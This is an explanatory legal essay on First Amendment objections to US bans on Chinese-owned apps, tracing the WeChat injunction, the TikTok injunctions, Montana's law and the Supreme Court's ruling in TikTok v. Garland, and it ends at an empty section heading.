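# First Amendment objections to banning Chinese AI apps, from the WeChat injunction to TikTok v. Garland

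## The free-speech tests and the WeChat injunction of 2020

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Since 2020, people in the United States have invoked it against several federal attempts to shut out Chinese-owned apps. The government has argued mainly that China could use the apps to obtain Americans' personal data (the data-collection rationale) and to covertly shape what Americans see on them (the content-manipulation rationale). Users and civil-liberties groups answer that closing an app also cuts off the people in the United States who speak and read through it. In September 2020, a federal judge in San Francisco found that objection serious enough to block a ban on the messaging app WeChat. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law against the video app TikTok. The federal government has also partly restricted Chinese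 AI systems, and in 2026 it considered going further, so the same constitutional questions now arise for AI.

### What an app ban forbids

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020), reprinted the list of dealings with WeChat that the Commerce Department meant to prohibit from September 20, 2020. Companies in the United States could no longer:

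- distribute or update the app through an app store
- host it on servers in the country
- speed up its traffic with content-delivery services, which keep copies of data close to users
- carry its traffic under direct contracts with other networks
- move money through it to or from people in the United States
- build its code or functions into other software.

None of this made it an offense to use WeChat. On September 16 government lawyers assured the court that Commerce did not intend to penalize people for downloading the app or sending messages on it. People who already had WeChat on their phones would have kept it, but without updates or the American services that make it run well. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said WeChat would be shut down in the United States "for all practical purposes."

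The government argued that the First Amendment does not apply to a measure of this kind. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Circuit Rule 27-3 Emergency Motion for a Stay Pending Appeal* (2020) relied on the rule that the government may regulate commerce and conduct even if this incidentally restricts speech. Its main precedent was Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986), in which the Supreme Court let officials close a bookstore on public-health grounds without free-speech review. In its *Reply in Support of Emergency Motion for a Stay Pending Appeal* (2020), the department compared WeChat to a bookstore that China was using as a base for espionage.

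Arcara has exceptions, which the department acknowledged. Courts apply the First Amendment when the regulated conduct is itself expressive, as with burning a draft card. They also apply it when a rule inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as with a tax on large purchases of newsprint and ink. The WeChat users had a more recent example in Backpage.com v. Dart (2015), where a federal appeals court stopped a sheriff from cutting off a classified-ads website's credit-card business. The department conceded that officials may not escape review by "gerrymandering regulations of upstream economic activity." But it distinguished the case by motive, arguing that the sheriff disliked what the website published, while Commerce wanted to keep data away from China.

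The bookstore comparison has two weaknesses. A health code applies to every building, whereas Executive Order 13943 named one communications app. A bookseller can also reopen down the street with the same stock, but people who lose a messaging app can't easily replace it, because another app is useful only if their contacts already use it.

### Whose speech counts

The rights at issue belong to people in the United States. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The Justice Department cited that decision to oppose any claim on behalf of Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat. Tencent did not sue, and the plaintiffs were the nonprofit U.S. WeChat Users Alliance, a business and several individual users, who asserted their own rights to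 speak, associate and worship. Americans also have a right to receive information, including from foreigners.

### The tests

A prior restraint is a government act that stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. Courts treat prior restraints with great suspicion because the public never hears what the government suppressed.

Judges also ask whether a law is content-based or content-neutral. A law is content-based if it targets speech because of its subject or message, or if the government's justification for the law depends on that subject or message. Otherwise it is content-neutral. Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. In practice, the government loses if a less restrictive measure would have served that interest.

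A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. For rules on the time, place or manner of speech, the Supreme Court added in Ward v. Rock Against Racism (1989) that they must leave open adequate other channels for communication. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government does not have to choose the least restrictive option, but it loses if a substantial part of the burden on speech does not advance its goal.

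The two sides in the WeChat case disagreed about which test applied. The U.S. WeChat Users Alliance's *Plaintiffs' Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020) called the ban a prior restraint because it kept users from speaking without official approval. The users also argued that the ban was content-based. Commerce had given TikTok, whose users are not mainly Chinese speakers, more time than WeChat, and they took this as a sign that the government was singling out speech within the Chinese community. The Justice Department replied that the ban did not forbid anyone to say anything in particular and that each of its prohibitions served to stop data collection. The department called the references to Chinese censorship and disinformation in President Trump's order immaterial.

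### Executive Order 13943 and the people it affected

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13943 on August 6, 2020, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets a president block dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency. The order gave Commerce 45 days to specify which transactions with Tencent it would prohibit. Trump wrote that WeChat "automatically captures vast swaths of information" from its users and so threatened to give the Chinese Communist Party access to Americans' personal data. He cited a researcher's reported discovery of a Chinese database holding billions of WeChat messages, some of them from users in the United States. The plaintiffs answered that an investigation had traced the database to a data breach. Trump also gave a second rationale in the order, that WeChat reportedly censors politically sensitive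 content and might serve disinformation campaigns.

The users sued on August 21, before Commerce had published its list. Commerce published it on September 18, two days before the ban was due to begin, and the court had the parties file a new motion, an amended complaint and an opposition that same day. Both sides had agreed to let Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decide the case, and she ruled on September 19.

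WeChat, which combines messaging, calls, a social network and payments, then had more than 1.2 billion users worldwide and 19 million regular users in the United States. The plaintiffs' evidence gave two reasons why its American users could not switch to another app. China blocks Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter, so WeChat is often the only way to reach family and colleagues there. Language was also a barrier. According to one expert declaration, four in ten Chinese people in the United States have limited English, as do six in ten of those born abroad.

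The court gave the most space to evidence from Elaine Peng, a plaintiff who founded the Mental Health Association for Chinese Communities in 2013. Peng ran one WeChat group for 110 volunteers and another with 420 members, including patients and their families. The charity served more than 400 people, most of whom were elderly, spoke little English or both. Their conditions included schizophrenia, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Volunteers had taught many of them to use WeChat. Staff counseled people one-on-one through the app, used the chat histories to plan treatment and kept contact and medical details there. Peng knew of no way to transfer those records. The charity had once used the app's live location sharing to prevent a suicide. Peng had spent about a month trying to move people to other apps but found that most could not switch.

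This was unusually good evidence for a free-speech case because it showed particular people losing a particular channel of communication. It also covered political speech, since Peng used WeChat to organize teams that explained voter registration in Chinese.

### Judge Beeler's reasoning

Beeler began with the ban's effect, not its legal form. The government had offered little evidence that WeChat would survive the prohibitions, perhaps, she noted, because Ross had already conceded that it would not. If the ban removed the plaintiffs' main platform, it was arguably "the equivalent of censorship of speech or a prior restraint on it." She compared it with another ban that closed off a whole medium, a city's prohibition of nearly all residential signs, which the Supreme Court struck down in City of Ladue v. Gilleo (1994).

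She then assumed the government was right about the test and applied intermediate scrutiny, but the ban still looked too broad. National security was plainly a significant interest, and the government had shown that China's activities in general raised serious concerns. But it had offered "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for every American user would address them. Later in the order she called the specific evidence about WeChat "modest."

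The government pointed out that other messaging apps exist. Beeler accepted the plaintiffs' evidence that these were not workable substitutes for Chinese speakers with limited English, or for anyone whose contacts lived in China. She also saw obvious alternatives to a complete ban, such as barring WeChat from official devices, as Australia had done for its defense agency, or taking other steps to secure data.

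The government had cited two decisions to show that it may restrict speech to protect data. One upheld a ban on a credit agency's sale of consumers' financial information, and the other upheld a prosecution for selling a tool that removed copying restrictions from e-books. Beeler thought the speech in those cases was hardly comparable to a community's daily conversation.

At the hearing, the government also cited a newspaper opinion piece arguing that a ban would be good for human rights because WeChat keeps its users inside a censored world. Beeler called this an important point and agreed that the United States might not want to reward Chinese censorship. But she responded by quoting another executive order, from that May, in which Trump had written that social media platforms function as a modern "public square."

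This reasoning relied heavily on the lack of substitutes, which also drew the Justice Department's sharpest later criticism. The department argued that the First Amendment does not guarantee a "preferred method of communication," and that China's blocking of other apps did not give users a right to keep WeChat. The first point is legally sound, but under the appeals-court precedent the department quoted, a rule fails if it forecloses an entire medium of expression for a particular community, which is close to what Peng described. A ban on an app with near equivalents in the same language would be much easier to defend on this point.

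The government maintained both that existing users would lose little, since the app would stay on their phones, and that the ban was necessary to keep those users' data from Chinese intelligence. These claims were also in tension, because the less the ban disrupted WeChat, the less data collection it would have stopped.

### What the order did not decide

A court can grant a preliminary injunction, which keeps things as they are while a case goes on, without deciding who will win. Usually the plaintiff must show that it is likely to succeed. Federal courts in the western states also accept a lower showing of "serious questions going to the merits" if the balance of hardships tips sharply toward the plaintiff and the other requirements are met. Beeler used this lower standard.

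Several accounts overstated Beeler's ruling. Caridas (2020), a lawyer at Perkins Coie, wrote that the plaintiffs had shown a "substantial likelihood of success" on the First Amendment claim. WGBH's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Administration's U.S. WeChat Ban* (2020) reported a ruling that the ban violated free speech. The confusion is understandable, because Beeler wrote that the prohibitions "burden substantially more speech than is necessary." But she based that statement on the limited record before her, and it supported only a finding of serious questions. She never decided whether the ban was content-based or whether strict scrutiny applied.

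The users had also argued that the emergency-powers statute did not authorize the ban, because Congress had exempted personal communications from the statute's powers. Beeler wrote that she could not conclude from the record and arguments that they were likely to win on this claim. She also did not find them likely to succeed on their vagueness and administrative-procedure claims. The injunction applied nationwide, because a network limited to four states would not have helped the plaintiffs, but it blocked only the six listed prohibitions and left Commerce free to draw up others.

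### The TikTok injunctions of 2020

Trump had signed a parallel order against TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, on the same day as the WeChat order. It failed in court too, for a different reason. The emergency-powers statute denies the president authority to regulate two things, "directly or indirectly":

- personal communication that does not involve a transfer of anything of value
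- the import or export of "information or informational materials," in any format or medium.

O'Melveny's *Preliminary Injunctions Delay Implementation of Commerce Department Orders Targeting TikTok and WeChat* (2020), a law firm's comparison of the cases, describes how Judge Carl Nichols in Washington, DC applied both exemptions on September 27. TikTok had also raised the First Amendment, but Nichols focused on the statute. Users share videos, art and news on TikTok, so cutting them off would indirectly regulate informational materials crossing the border and indirectly prevent personal communications. Nichols did not accept the government's argument, also made in the WeChat case, that it was regulating only dealings between businesses. His first injunction blocked only the ban on downloads and updates. On December 7 he also blocked the remaining prohibitions, which would "effectively ban"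 TikTok, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020).

Between those two rulings, TikTok creators won a separate injunction in Pennsylvania in Marland v. Trump. The American Society of International Law (ASIL 2021) reported that Judge Wendy Beetlestone considered the effect on users, who could no longer exchange material on the app, rather than relying on the label "business-to-business". She thought the government had ignored "Congress's deliberate insertion of the word 'indirectly'" into the statute.

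The three judges agreed about how an app ban works in practice but disagreed, at least provisionally, about the statute. They may have disagreed partly because Beeler's short passage on the statute dealt only with personal communication, although the users' renewed motion had also raised informational materials.

The difference in legal grounds mattered more than the outcomes did at the time. Congress wrote the exemptions and can pass new laws that bypass them, as it did in 2024 with an act aimed at TikTok and similar apps, but it cannot bypass the First Amendment. The TikTok rulings limited what a president could do under one statute and left open whether Congress could itself ban an app.

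### How the WeChat case ended

On September 24 the government asked Beeler to suspend her injunction, and on October 2 it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to do the same. The government now filed the Commerce memorandum behind the ban, which it had not given her in September because of the rushed timetable. In it, Commerce described Tencent's cooperation with Chinese security services and warned that China could "build dossiers on millions of U.S. persons." The Justice Department also objected to the kind of proof Beeler had demanded, citing Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that the government may act on informed judgment to prevent a threat and need not wait for concrete evidence of harm.

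That objection is serious because intelligence agencies can rarely prove what a foreign government will do with data it might obtain. But deferring to the government on the size of a threat does not settle whether a complete ban is the right response, and the new filings hurt the government on that question by revealing that Tencent had offered a compromise. The U.S. WeChat Users Alliance's *Ninth Circuit Denies Government's Latest Attempt to Ban WeChat* (2020) lists the terms: a separate American version of the app, data storage with a US cloud provider, a US-based entity with government-approved governance, source code review and regular audits. Commerce had insisted on a complete sale because, according to the Justice Department, the plan still meant trusting a company that cooperates with Chinese intelligence and may not disclose that it does.

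Beeler refused the request on October 23. Courthouse News reported that she had also read a classified risk assessment. She found that it "illuminates the threat" from Tencent but still did not think the ban was narrowly tailored. She cited engineers who recommended much the same safeguards that Tencent had proposed. In September she could fault the government for thin evidence. This second ruling deserves more weight because she reached the same result with a fuller record.

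Three days later the Ninth Circuit also refused, in a four-paragraph order. Judges William Fletcher, Marsha Berzon and Jay Bybee wrote that the government had not shown "an imminent, irreparable injury" while the appeal was pending. The users' lead lawyer, Michael Bien, said that all four judges had found that the balance of hardships favored his clients' First Amendment interests, which was a broader claim than the panel's stated ground.

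The appeal went ahead on an expedited schedule. The ACLU supported the users in its *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*. EFF (2020), the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Internet Society also supported them in a joint brief, warning that blocking security updates would leave WeChat's American users less safe. Early in 2021 the new Biden administration had the litigation paused so it could review the evidence. Biden revoked both of Trump's orders on June 9. Thompson Hine's *TikTok and WeChat National Security Cases Are Dismissed* (2021) records voluntary dismissals on July 14 and August 10, on the ground that the revocation had left nothing to decide.

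Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fee Settlement Agreement and Release* (2021), signed on October 20, the government agreed to pay the WeChat plaintiffs $900,000 for legal fees and costs, and neither side admitted anything about the merits. The agreement came with a stipulation of dismissal that had not yet been filed, which suggests that the dismissal that summer had closed only the appeal. The Ninth Circuit never ruled on the free-speech claim, and a trial judge's preliminary orders do not bind other courts.

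## The case made by the ACLU, EFF and the Knight Institute

After the WeChat case ended, the next complete ban on a Chinese-owned app came from Montana, which passed SB 419 in May 2023. The law banned TikTok from operating in the state and made the company liable if anyone there used the app. Montana defended the law in court as consumer protection against TikTok's data practices. But according to *Alario v. Knudsen*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, the law's text gave another reason, which was TikTok's failure to remove certain lawful speech.

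TikTok and several Montana users sued within days, and on November 30, 2023, Judge Donald Molloy blocked the law before it took effect. He wrote that the legislature had "used an axe" when it needed "a constitutional scalpel." Molloy found that the law probably violated the First Amendment, interfered with commerce between states and intruded on matters that federal law controls. Lawfare observed that this reasoning suggested a federal ban would fare better. The objections based on interstate commerce and federal law apply only to state laws, not to acts of Congress.

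Montana's appeal stalled while the federal ban was in dispute. In January 2026 TikTok announced a joint venture for its US business, with ByteDance as a minority owner. That triggered a clause in the Montana law voiding the ban if a company outside a foreign adversary's control acquired TikTok. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Drops Montana-Ban Challenge After Joint-Venture Formation* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to end the case on February 20. As in the WeChat case, no appeals court ruled on the free-speech claim.

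In April 2024 President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (the 2024 Act). It barred US companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok from January 19, 2025, unless the app went through a qualified divestiture, a sale that the president finds ends foreign-adversary control. The president could also designate other apps for the same treatment. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users challenged the Act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it on December 6, 2024, in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland*. Judge Douglas Ginsburg's majority opinion assumed that strict scrutiny applied and found that the Act met it. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but applied intermediate scrutiny.

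Civil-liberties groups supported the challengers but emphasized somewhat different points. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, in a December 2024 Supreme Court brief with the media-policy group Free Press and the writers' organization PEN America, stressed Americans' right to hear from abroad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, stressed that a ban would close an entire medium. For the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the main problem was the lack of evidence, as its lawyers Gorski and Toomey (2025) explained in *Banning TikTok is Unconstitutional. The Supreme Court Must Step In*. The Knight Institute, EFF and ACLU also joined an emergency brief urging the Supreme Court to take the case. According to the Knight Institute, they argued in that brief that Congress had meant to suppress views that legislators feared TikTok might amplify.

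### The right to receive foreign speech

During the 1950s the government held back mail from abroad that officials considered communist propaganda, including Lenin's *Selected Works* and a book called *Chess for Beginners*. President Kennedy stopped the practice in 1961, but Congress revived it the next year. Under the new law, people could still legally read foreign mail that the Treasury had classed as "communist political propaganda," but the post office detained it and delivered it only if the addressee asked for it in writing.

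The Supreme Court still struck it down unanimously, in Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965). The justices reasoned that the requirement was "almost certain to have a deterrent effect" because people would hesitate to put their names to a request for material that federal officials had condemned. Chauvin (2025) notes in *Foreign Influence and the Immorality of Censorship* that the justices were particularly concerned about people in "sensitive positions."

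Two other cases mark the limits of this right. In Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), Americans sued because the government had refused entry to a Belgian journalist they wanted to meet. The Court agreed that the case involved their right to receive ideas, but they lost because Congress has full power over which foreigners may enter the country. In Meese v. Keene (1987), a man who wanted to show three films from a Canadian government agency objected to a law that labeled them "political propaganda." He lost because the label did not stop anyone from getting the films. Neither case allowed the government to withhold foreign speech itself from people who want it.

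The Knight First Amendment Institute applied the right to receive foreign speech to TikTok's recommendation algorithm. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court had treated a platform's selection of posts as a form of speech. The institute argued that ByteDance's selection is therefore foreign speech that Americans may choose to receive, and that a forced sale would take it away even if the app survived. It reasoned that if requiring people to request their mail in writing was too great a burden on that right, a ban must be a greater one.

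The D.C. Circuit majority answered that the Act left Americans free to read as much Chinese propaganda as they liked, on TikTok or elsewhere, and that TikTok's new owners could show the same mix of videos. Srinivasan added that Lamont rested on the "narrow ground" that people had to identify themselves to the government to get their mail, and that the case did not involve covert manipulation.

The institute has the stronger argument about burdens. The postal law discouraged readers by making them identify themselves, and it does not follow that a law cutting them off altogether would be lawful. But the point about secrecy is harder to answer. The people who received notices from the post office knew what kind of mail they were requesting, but a TikTok user cannot tell whether a video appears because other people liked it or because a foreign government wanted it seen.

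### Cold War censorship and radio licenses

The Knight First Amendment Institute also asked the justices to be suspicious of the Act because it resembled past censorship. Under the McCarran-Walter Act of 1952, the government kept out foreign writers such as Gabriel García Márquez and Doris Lessing. Congress permanently repealed the relevant provisions in 1990. The institute listed eleven countries that had already banned TikTok, among them Iran, North Korea and China, which allows only a censored domestic version.

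Srinivasan relied on a different history, that of federal limits on foreign control of communications. Congress limited radio licenses to US citizens and companies in 1912. In 1927 it excluded any company with a foreign director or officer, or with a fifth of its stock owned by foreigners. In 1934 it extended the limits to foreign-dominated parent companies, after the Navy had warned of espionage and "subversive propaganda." Similar controls now cover telephone and data lines. In 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) revoked the license of China Telecom's American subsidiary, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision the next year. The Supreme Court had recently relied on a long regulatory tradition when it declined to apply strict scrutiny to a billboard law, and Srinivasan thought the same reasoning applied to TikTok.

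Gorski and Toomey called the comparison with radio misleading. Broadcast frequencies are limited and have to be allocated, they wrote, but the internet has room for any number of apps. Srinivasan had acknowledged that broadcasting is a special case, which is why he also cited the rules for wired lines. But the FCC's concern with those lines was that China could spy on or disrupt traffic. The wired-line rules are therefore a good precedent for the data-collection rationale but a weaker one for the content-manipulation rationale. The closest precedents for restricting apps over content manipulation come from broadcasting, where the ACLU's objection applies.

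### A ban on an entire medium

EFF and six other nonprofits made the broadest objection in a June 2024 brief to the D.C. Circuit, arguing that the Act "deliberately singles out a particular medium of expression for a blanket prohibition" and imposes a prior restraint (quoted in Communications Litigation Today, *EFF, 6 Other Nonprofits Urge D.C. Circuit to Reject 'Sweeping' Federal TikTok*, 2024). The ACLU argued that the government must therefore show that a ban is the only way to prevent serious, imminent harm to national security. This standard is more demanding than the strict scrutiny the appeals court described, which does not require the harm to be imminent.

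The Knight First Amendment Institute concentrated on the loss of TikTok as a medium for speech and mostly left prior restraint to the other groups. It relied on City of Ladue v. Gilleo, the yard-sign case that Judge Beeler had used in the WeChat order, and on Packingham v. North Carolina (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media sites open to minors. The institute also rejected the idea that TikTok's users can go elsewhere. It argued that the government could not close one newspaper just because people can read another, and that each platform has its own features, audience and communities.

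The groups won on the preliminary question of whether the First Amendment applied at all. The government had again cited Arcara, the bookstore case, to argue that it did not. The D.C. Circuit majority called this argument "ambitious" and rejected it, because Congress had singled out a company engaged in expression. But the judges did not accept that the Act was a prior restraint, because it let TikTok continue under new owners with the same videos and users.

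That answer depends on whether a sale is possible. TikTok argued that 270 days was too short to separate the app from ByteDance, which the government did not rebut, and that China would refuse to let the algorithm be exported. The majority replied that a sale after the deadline would still lift the ban, and Srinivasan wrote that Congress need not legislate around another country's preferences. Ginsburg acknowledged that without a sale the app would effectively be unavailable, at least for a time, but he attributed that burden to China, although users would lose the same amount of speech whichever government was to blame.

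"Prior restraint" is an awkward label for the 2024 Act, because no official reviews what anyone posts. In Lovell v. City of Griffin (1938), which the Knight Institute cited, a city required people to get official permission before handing out literature. The objection about closing a medium of communication is stronger, though it is easier to make for WeChat, whose users had shown that they could not reach their contacts any other way.

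### Legislators' statements about TikTok's content

A law with neutral wording still counts as content-based if the government adopted it because of disagreement with a message. The groups argued that Congress passed the TikTok law for this reason. Gorski and Toomey counted more than 20 legislators who had justified a ban by citing foreign propaganda or other objections to TikTok's content.

The Knight First Amendment Institute collected lawmakers' statements about the content on TikTok. Representative Mike Gallagher, the bill's lead sponsor, had called TikTok "digital fentanyl" in an article that blamed the app for young Americans' support of Hamas. Two days after introducing the bill, he said the most important reason for a ban was that young people might be getting all their news there. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell complained that pro-Ukraine and pro-Israel hashtags were comparatively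 rare on the app, and Pete Ricketts complained about the promotion of pro-Palestinian ones. Ed Markey, the only senator to speak against the bill, said his colleagues wanted to ban TikTok because of its "viewpoints."

The D.C. Circuit majority dismissed such remarks as "stray comments." Under United States v. O'Brien (1968), courts do not strike down an otherwise valid law because some legislators may have had bad motives. The judges looked at the law's text, which deals with ownership and allows every video to stay up after a sale. In the best version of this reply, Srinivasan argued that China might sometimes gain by promoting truthful or even anti-Chinese videos, for example to justify a hostile move against the United States. Congress wanted to stop that too, so in his view it was concerned with who controlled the feed, whatever the message.

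A lead sponsor's stated main reason is hard to dismiss as a stray remark. But the government's own court filings are better evidence for the groups, because judges also ask how the government justifies a law. In a part of its brief that the court quoted, the government named Taiwan as a "significant potential flashpoint." One of its witnesses pointed to an "outsized prevalence" on TikTok of topics that suit the Chinese Communist Party. The majority agreed that the content-manipulation rationale referred to content, so it assumed that strict scrutiny applied, as the groups had asked, but it upheld the law.

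They lost largely because the judges deferred to the government's view of the threat. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, but it did have information that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content in other countries at China's demand. TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content on China's orders. The majority thought this was enough to support a prediction that TikTok "would try to comply" with such orders in the United States. The ACLU's complaint about evidence is strongest on this point, because strict scrutiny normally requires the government to prove its case. But Ginsburg called the ruling "fact-bound" and relied on years of investigation and negotiation by Congress and the executive branch, so the government could not count on the same deference for an app it had barely studied.

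### Disclosure and privacy laws as alternatives

Finally, the groups argued that Congress could have reached its goals with less damage to speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute proposed countering covert manipulation by making platforms disclose how they recommend and moderate content, or by having the government tell the public about foreign propaganda. It proposed protecting data with a general privacy law limiting what any company may collect and transfer. In the institute's press statement *Knight Institute, Free Press, PEN America Urge Supreme Court to Strike Down* (2024), Free Press's policy counsel likewise said that banning one platform does not address the wider harvesting of data.

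The D.C. Circuit majority thought disclosure plainly inadequate and called reliance on government counterspeech "naïve." The institute replied that warning people is the most direct way to counter secrecy. A warning would tell users that manipulation is possible, but not which videos China had promoted. A duty to disclose the algorithm would also depend on the suspected company's honesty. Chauvin gives a better reason to prefer disclosure: the danger may be small, since foreign campaigns on social media appear to have had almost no effect on how Americans voted in 2016. But those campaigns relied mainly on fake accounts, and control of a platform's algorithm would be a more powerful tool.

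The privacy proposal is more substantial. Gorski and Toomey argued that banning TikTok would achieve little because China can buy Americans' data on the open market. Congress partly blocked this in the same legislative package as the 2024 Act, by forbidding data brokers to transfer sensitive personal data to foreign adversaries. The Knight Institute took this as proof that Congress could protect data without restricting speech, while the majority saw the two laws as complementary.

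The judges also doubted that the government could enforce a privacy rule against TikTok. The company had made its final offer of a security agreement in August 2022. A US subsidiary would guard Americans' data under government-approved managers, the software company Oracle would inspect the code, and officials could in some circumstances shut the app down. The government refused because some data would still reach China and it could neither monitor compliance nor trust ByteDance to comply. Tencent had offered similar safeguards for WeChat, and Beeler had counted them against the government. But the D.C. Circuit deferred to the executive branch's judgment, which followed more than two years of negotiation. The majority added that the shutdown power would itself put officials in control of a channel of communication, which was the problem in Lamont.

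This is a strong reply to any plan that lets data reach ByteDance and then relies on promises about how it will be used. It is less convincing against limits on what the app may collect. The creators had proposed such a limit for location data and contacts, but the majority answered that the government was also concerned about other kinds of data and could not monitor TikTok. A general privacy law could cover more kinds of data, but the monitoring problem would remain.

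Srinivasan did not have to settle any of this, because intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive option. The Supreme Court also applied intermediate scrutiny when it upheld the Act in January 2025 on the data-collection rationale.

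## What the Supreme Court decided in TikTok v. Garland

### How the 2024 Act works

The 2024 Act applies to app stores and internet hosting companies that help distribute, maintain or update a "foreign adversary controlled application" in the United States. Like the WeChat order, it does not punish people for using an app. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a briefing for Congress, gives the maximum penalty as $5,000 for each American who used or updated the app because of a company's violation. Because TikTok has 170 million American users, a company could in theory face a penalty of $850 billion.

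An app can come under the Act in two ways. Congress named ByteDance and TikTok, along with their subsidiaries and successors, in the Act, so no official had to make a finding about them. Any other app is covered only if a foreign adversary controls the company behind it and the president determines, after a public notice and reporting process, that the app poses a significant threat to national security. The app must also let users create, share and view content, and the company must have more than a million monthly users. The Act excludes companies that run apps mainly for product, business or travel reviews.

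The prohibitions begin 270 days after an app comes under the Act, which for TikTok meant January 19, 2025. The president may extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that there is a path to a sale, significant progress toward the sale and binding agreements to complete it.

A sale counts as a qualified divestiture only if the president finds that it ends the foreign adversary's control of the app and rules out any "operational relationship" between the app's US business and its former owners. Such a relationship includes cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

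### The opinion step by step

The Supreme Court took the case on December 18, 2024, heard argument on January 10 and ruled on January 17, two days before the deadline. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), an unsigned opinion with no dissents, the Court upheld the Act as applied to TikTok and the users who had sued.

The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They wrote that the Act does not regulate creators at all and regulates ByteDance only by requiring a sale. The challengers had found no case in which the Court treated a rule about corporate control as a direct regulation of speech. But the government did not dispute that ByteDance could not sell TikTok within 270 days, so the Act amounted to a ban, which the justices agreed would burden users' expression "in a non-trivial way." Arcara, the bookstore case, made an exception for rules that fall disproportionately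 on people engaged in expression, and the Act resembled such a rule. The justices had no settled framework for these cases, however, and they thought a law about a foreign adversary's control might be different.

*The TikTok Ban and Its Consequences*, a law column in Communications of the ACM, suggests that the justices probably could not have avoided the question if the Act had banned TikTok without the option of a sale. That would matter for a measure like the WeChat order, which is harder to describe as a rule about ownership.

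The Court then found the Act content-neutral. The Act applies to TikTok because of who controls it, and TikTok could not have avoided the law by showing different videos. The justices called the data-collection rationale "decidedly content agnostic" because it had nothing to do with what people said on the app. The challengers argued that the exclusion for review apps favored some subjects over others, but the justices did not rule on this because the exclusion affects only apps that the president designates.

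Singling out one company can be a way to punish its message. The justices acknowledged this danger but found that TikTok's size, the amount of sensitive data it collects and its exposure to Chinese control explained why the law singled it out. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collects. If a user shares a phone's contact list, the app can read the names, photos, job titles and notes stored there, including those of people who have never used TikTok. The company argued that China was unlikely to demand this data because it has better ways of gathering intelligence. The Supreme Court replied that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions. China had spent years assembling datasets on Americans, and its laws let it demand data from companies. The justices thought it reasonable to infer that China might use ByteDance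 to get Americans' data, even if it had not yet done so. They relied only on public evidence, not the classified material the government had filed. They also accepted that Congress had left alone other apps that collect a lot of data, because a legislature may deal with one part of a problem at a time.

The challengers again proposed disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and TikTok's security agreement as alternatives. The justices did not examine each one, because intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive option. They found the Act narrow enough because it imposed a "conditional ban" that a sale would lift.

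The challengers argued that the remaining rationale, preventing content manipulation, required strict scrutiny because Congress would not have passed the Act without it. The justices assumed for the sake of argument that this rationale concerned content, but concluded that Congress would have passed the same provisions to protect data alone. The House committee's report dealt overwhelmingly with data, and no legislator appeared to have disputed the risk to data.

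The challengers had one good piece of textual evidence that Congress cared about more than data, which was that the law forbids cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm after a sale. The government answered that ByteDance trains the algorithm in China on Americans' data and had refused to stop, and the justices accepted this.

The least convincing step in the opinion is the conclusion that Congress would have passed the law because of data collection alone. The justices required only that the record "adequately supports" that conclusion, although Gallagher, the bill's lead sponsor, had called propaganda "the greater concern." His remark doesn't prove that Congress would have done nothing about data, but it is hard to know what 431 other members would have done without one of their two main reasons. The Court resolved that doubt in the government's favor.

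### What the ruling left open

The justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their holding. They did not decide:

- whether the content-manipulation rationale is content-based, or whether it could justify a ban by itself
- which test applies when Congress has both content-based and content-neutral reasons for a law
- whether the First Amendment applies at all to an ownership rule that closes a platform
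- whether the exclusion for review apps makes the Act's general designation route content-based.

The justices also limited the ruling to TikTok, writing that "a law targeting any other speaker" would need its own inquiry. The Congressional Research Service noted that app stores and hosting companies were not parties to the case and could still bring their own free-speech claims.

Two justices wrote separately. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined everything except the part that only assumed the First Amendment applied, because she thought precedent left "no doubt" that it did. Choosing and arranging videos is expression, she wrote, and the Act stops companies from distributing it unless ByteDance sells. She added that the Act limits TikTok's cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm even after a sale and burdens creators' right to associate with the publisher they prefer. But she agreed that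 the Act survived intermediate scrutiny.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He had "serious reservations" about calling the law content-neutral. He was also glad that his colleagues had not endorsed the content-manipulation rationale, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He believed Americans keep their right to make editorial choices even when they make them together with a foreign adversary.

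Gorsuch voted to uphold the Act because he considered countering the data threat a compelling interest and the remedy appropriate under any test. In his concurrence, he explained why particular alternatives would fail, which the main opinion did not do. Warnings to TikTok's users would not protect other people listed in their contacts. A ban on sending data abroad would be hard to enforce because TikTok's software is large and complex, and enforcement might require the government to monitor Americans' data. He called his views tentative because the justices had had only two weeks to consider the case.

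### Would the WeChat users win today?

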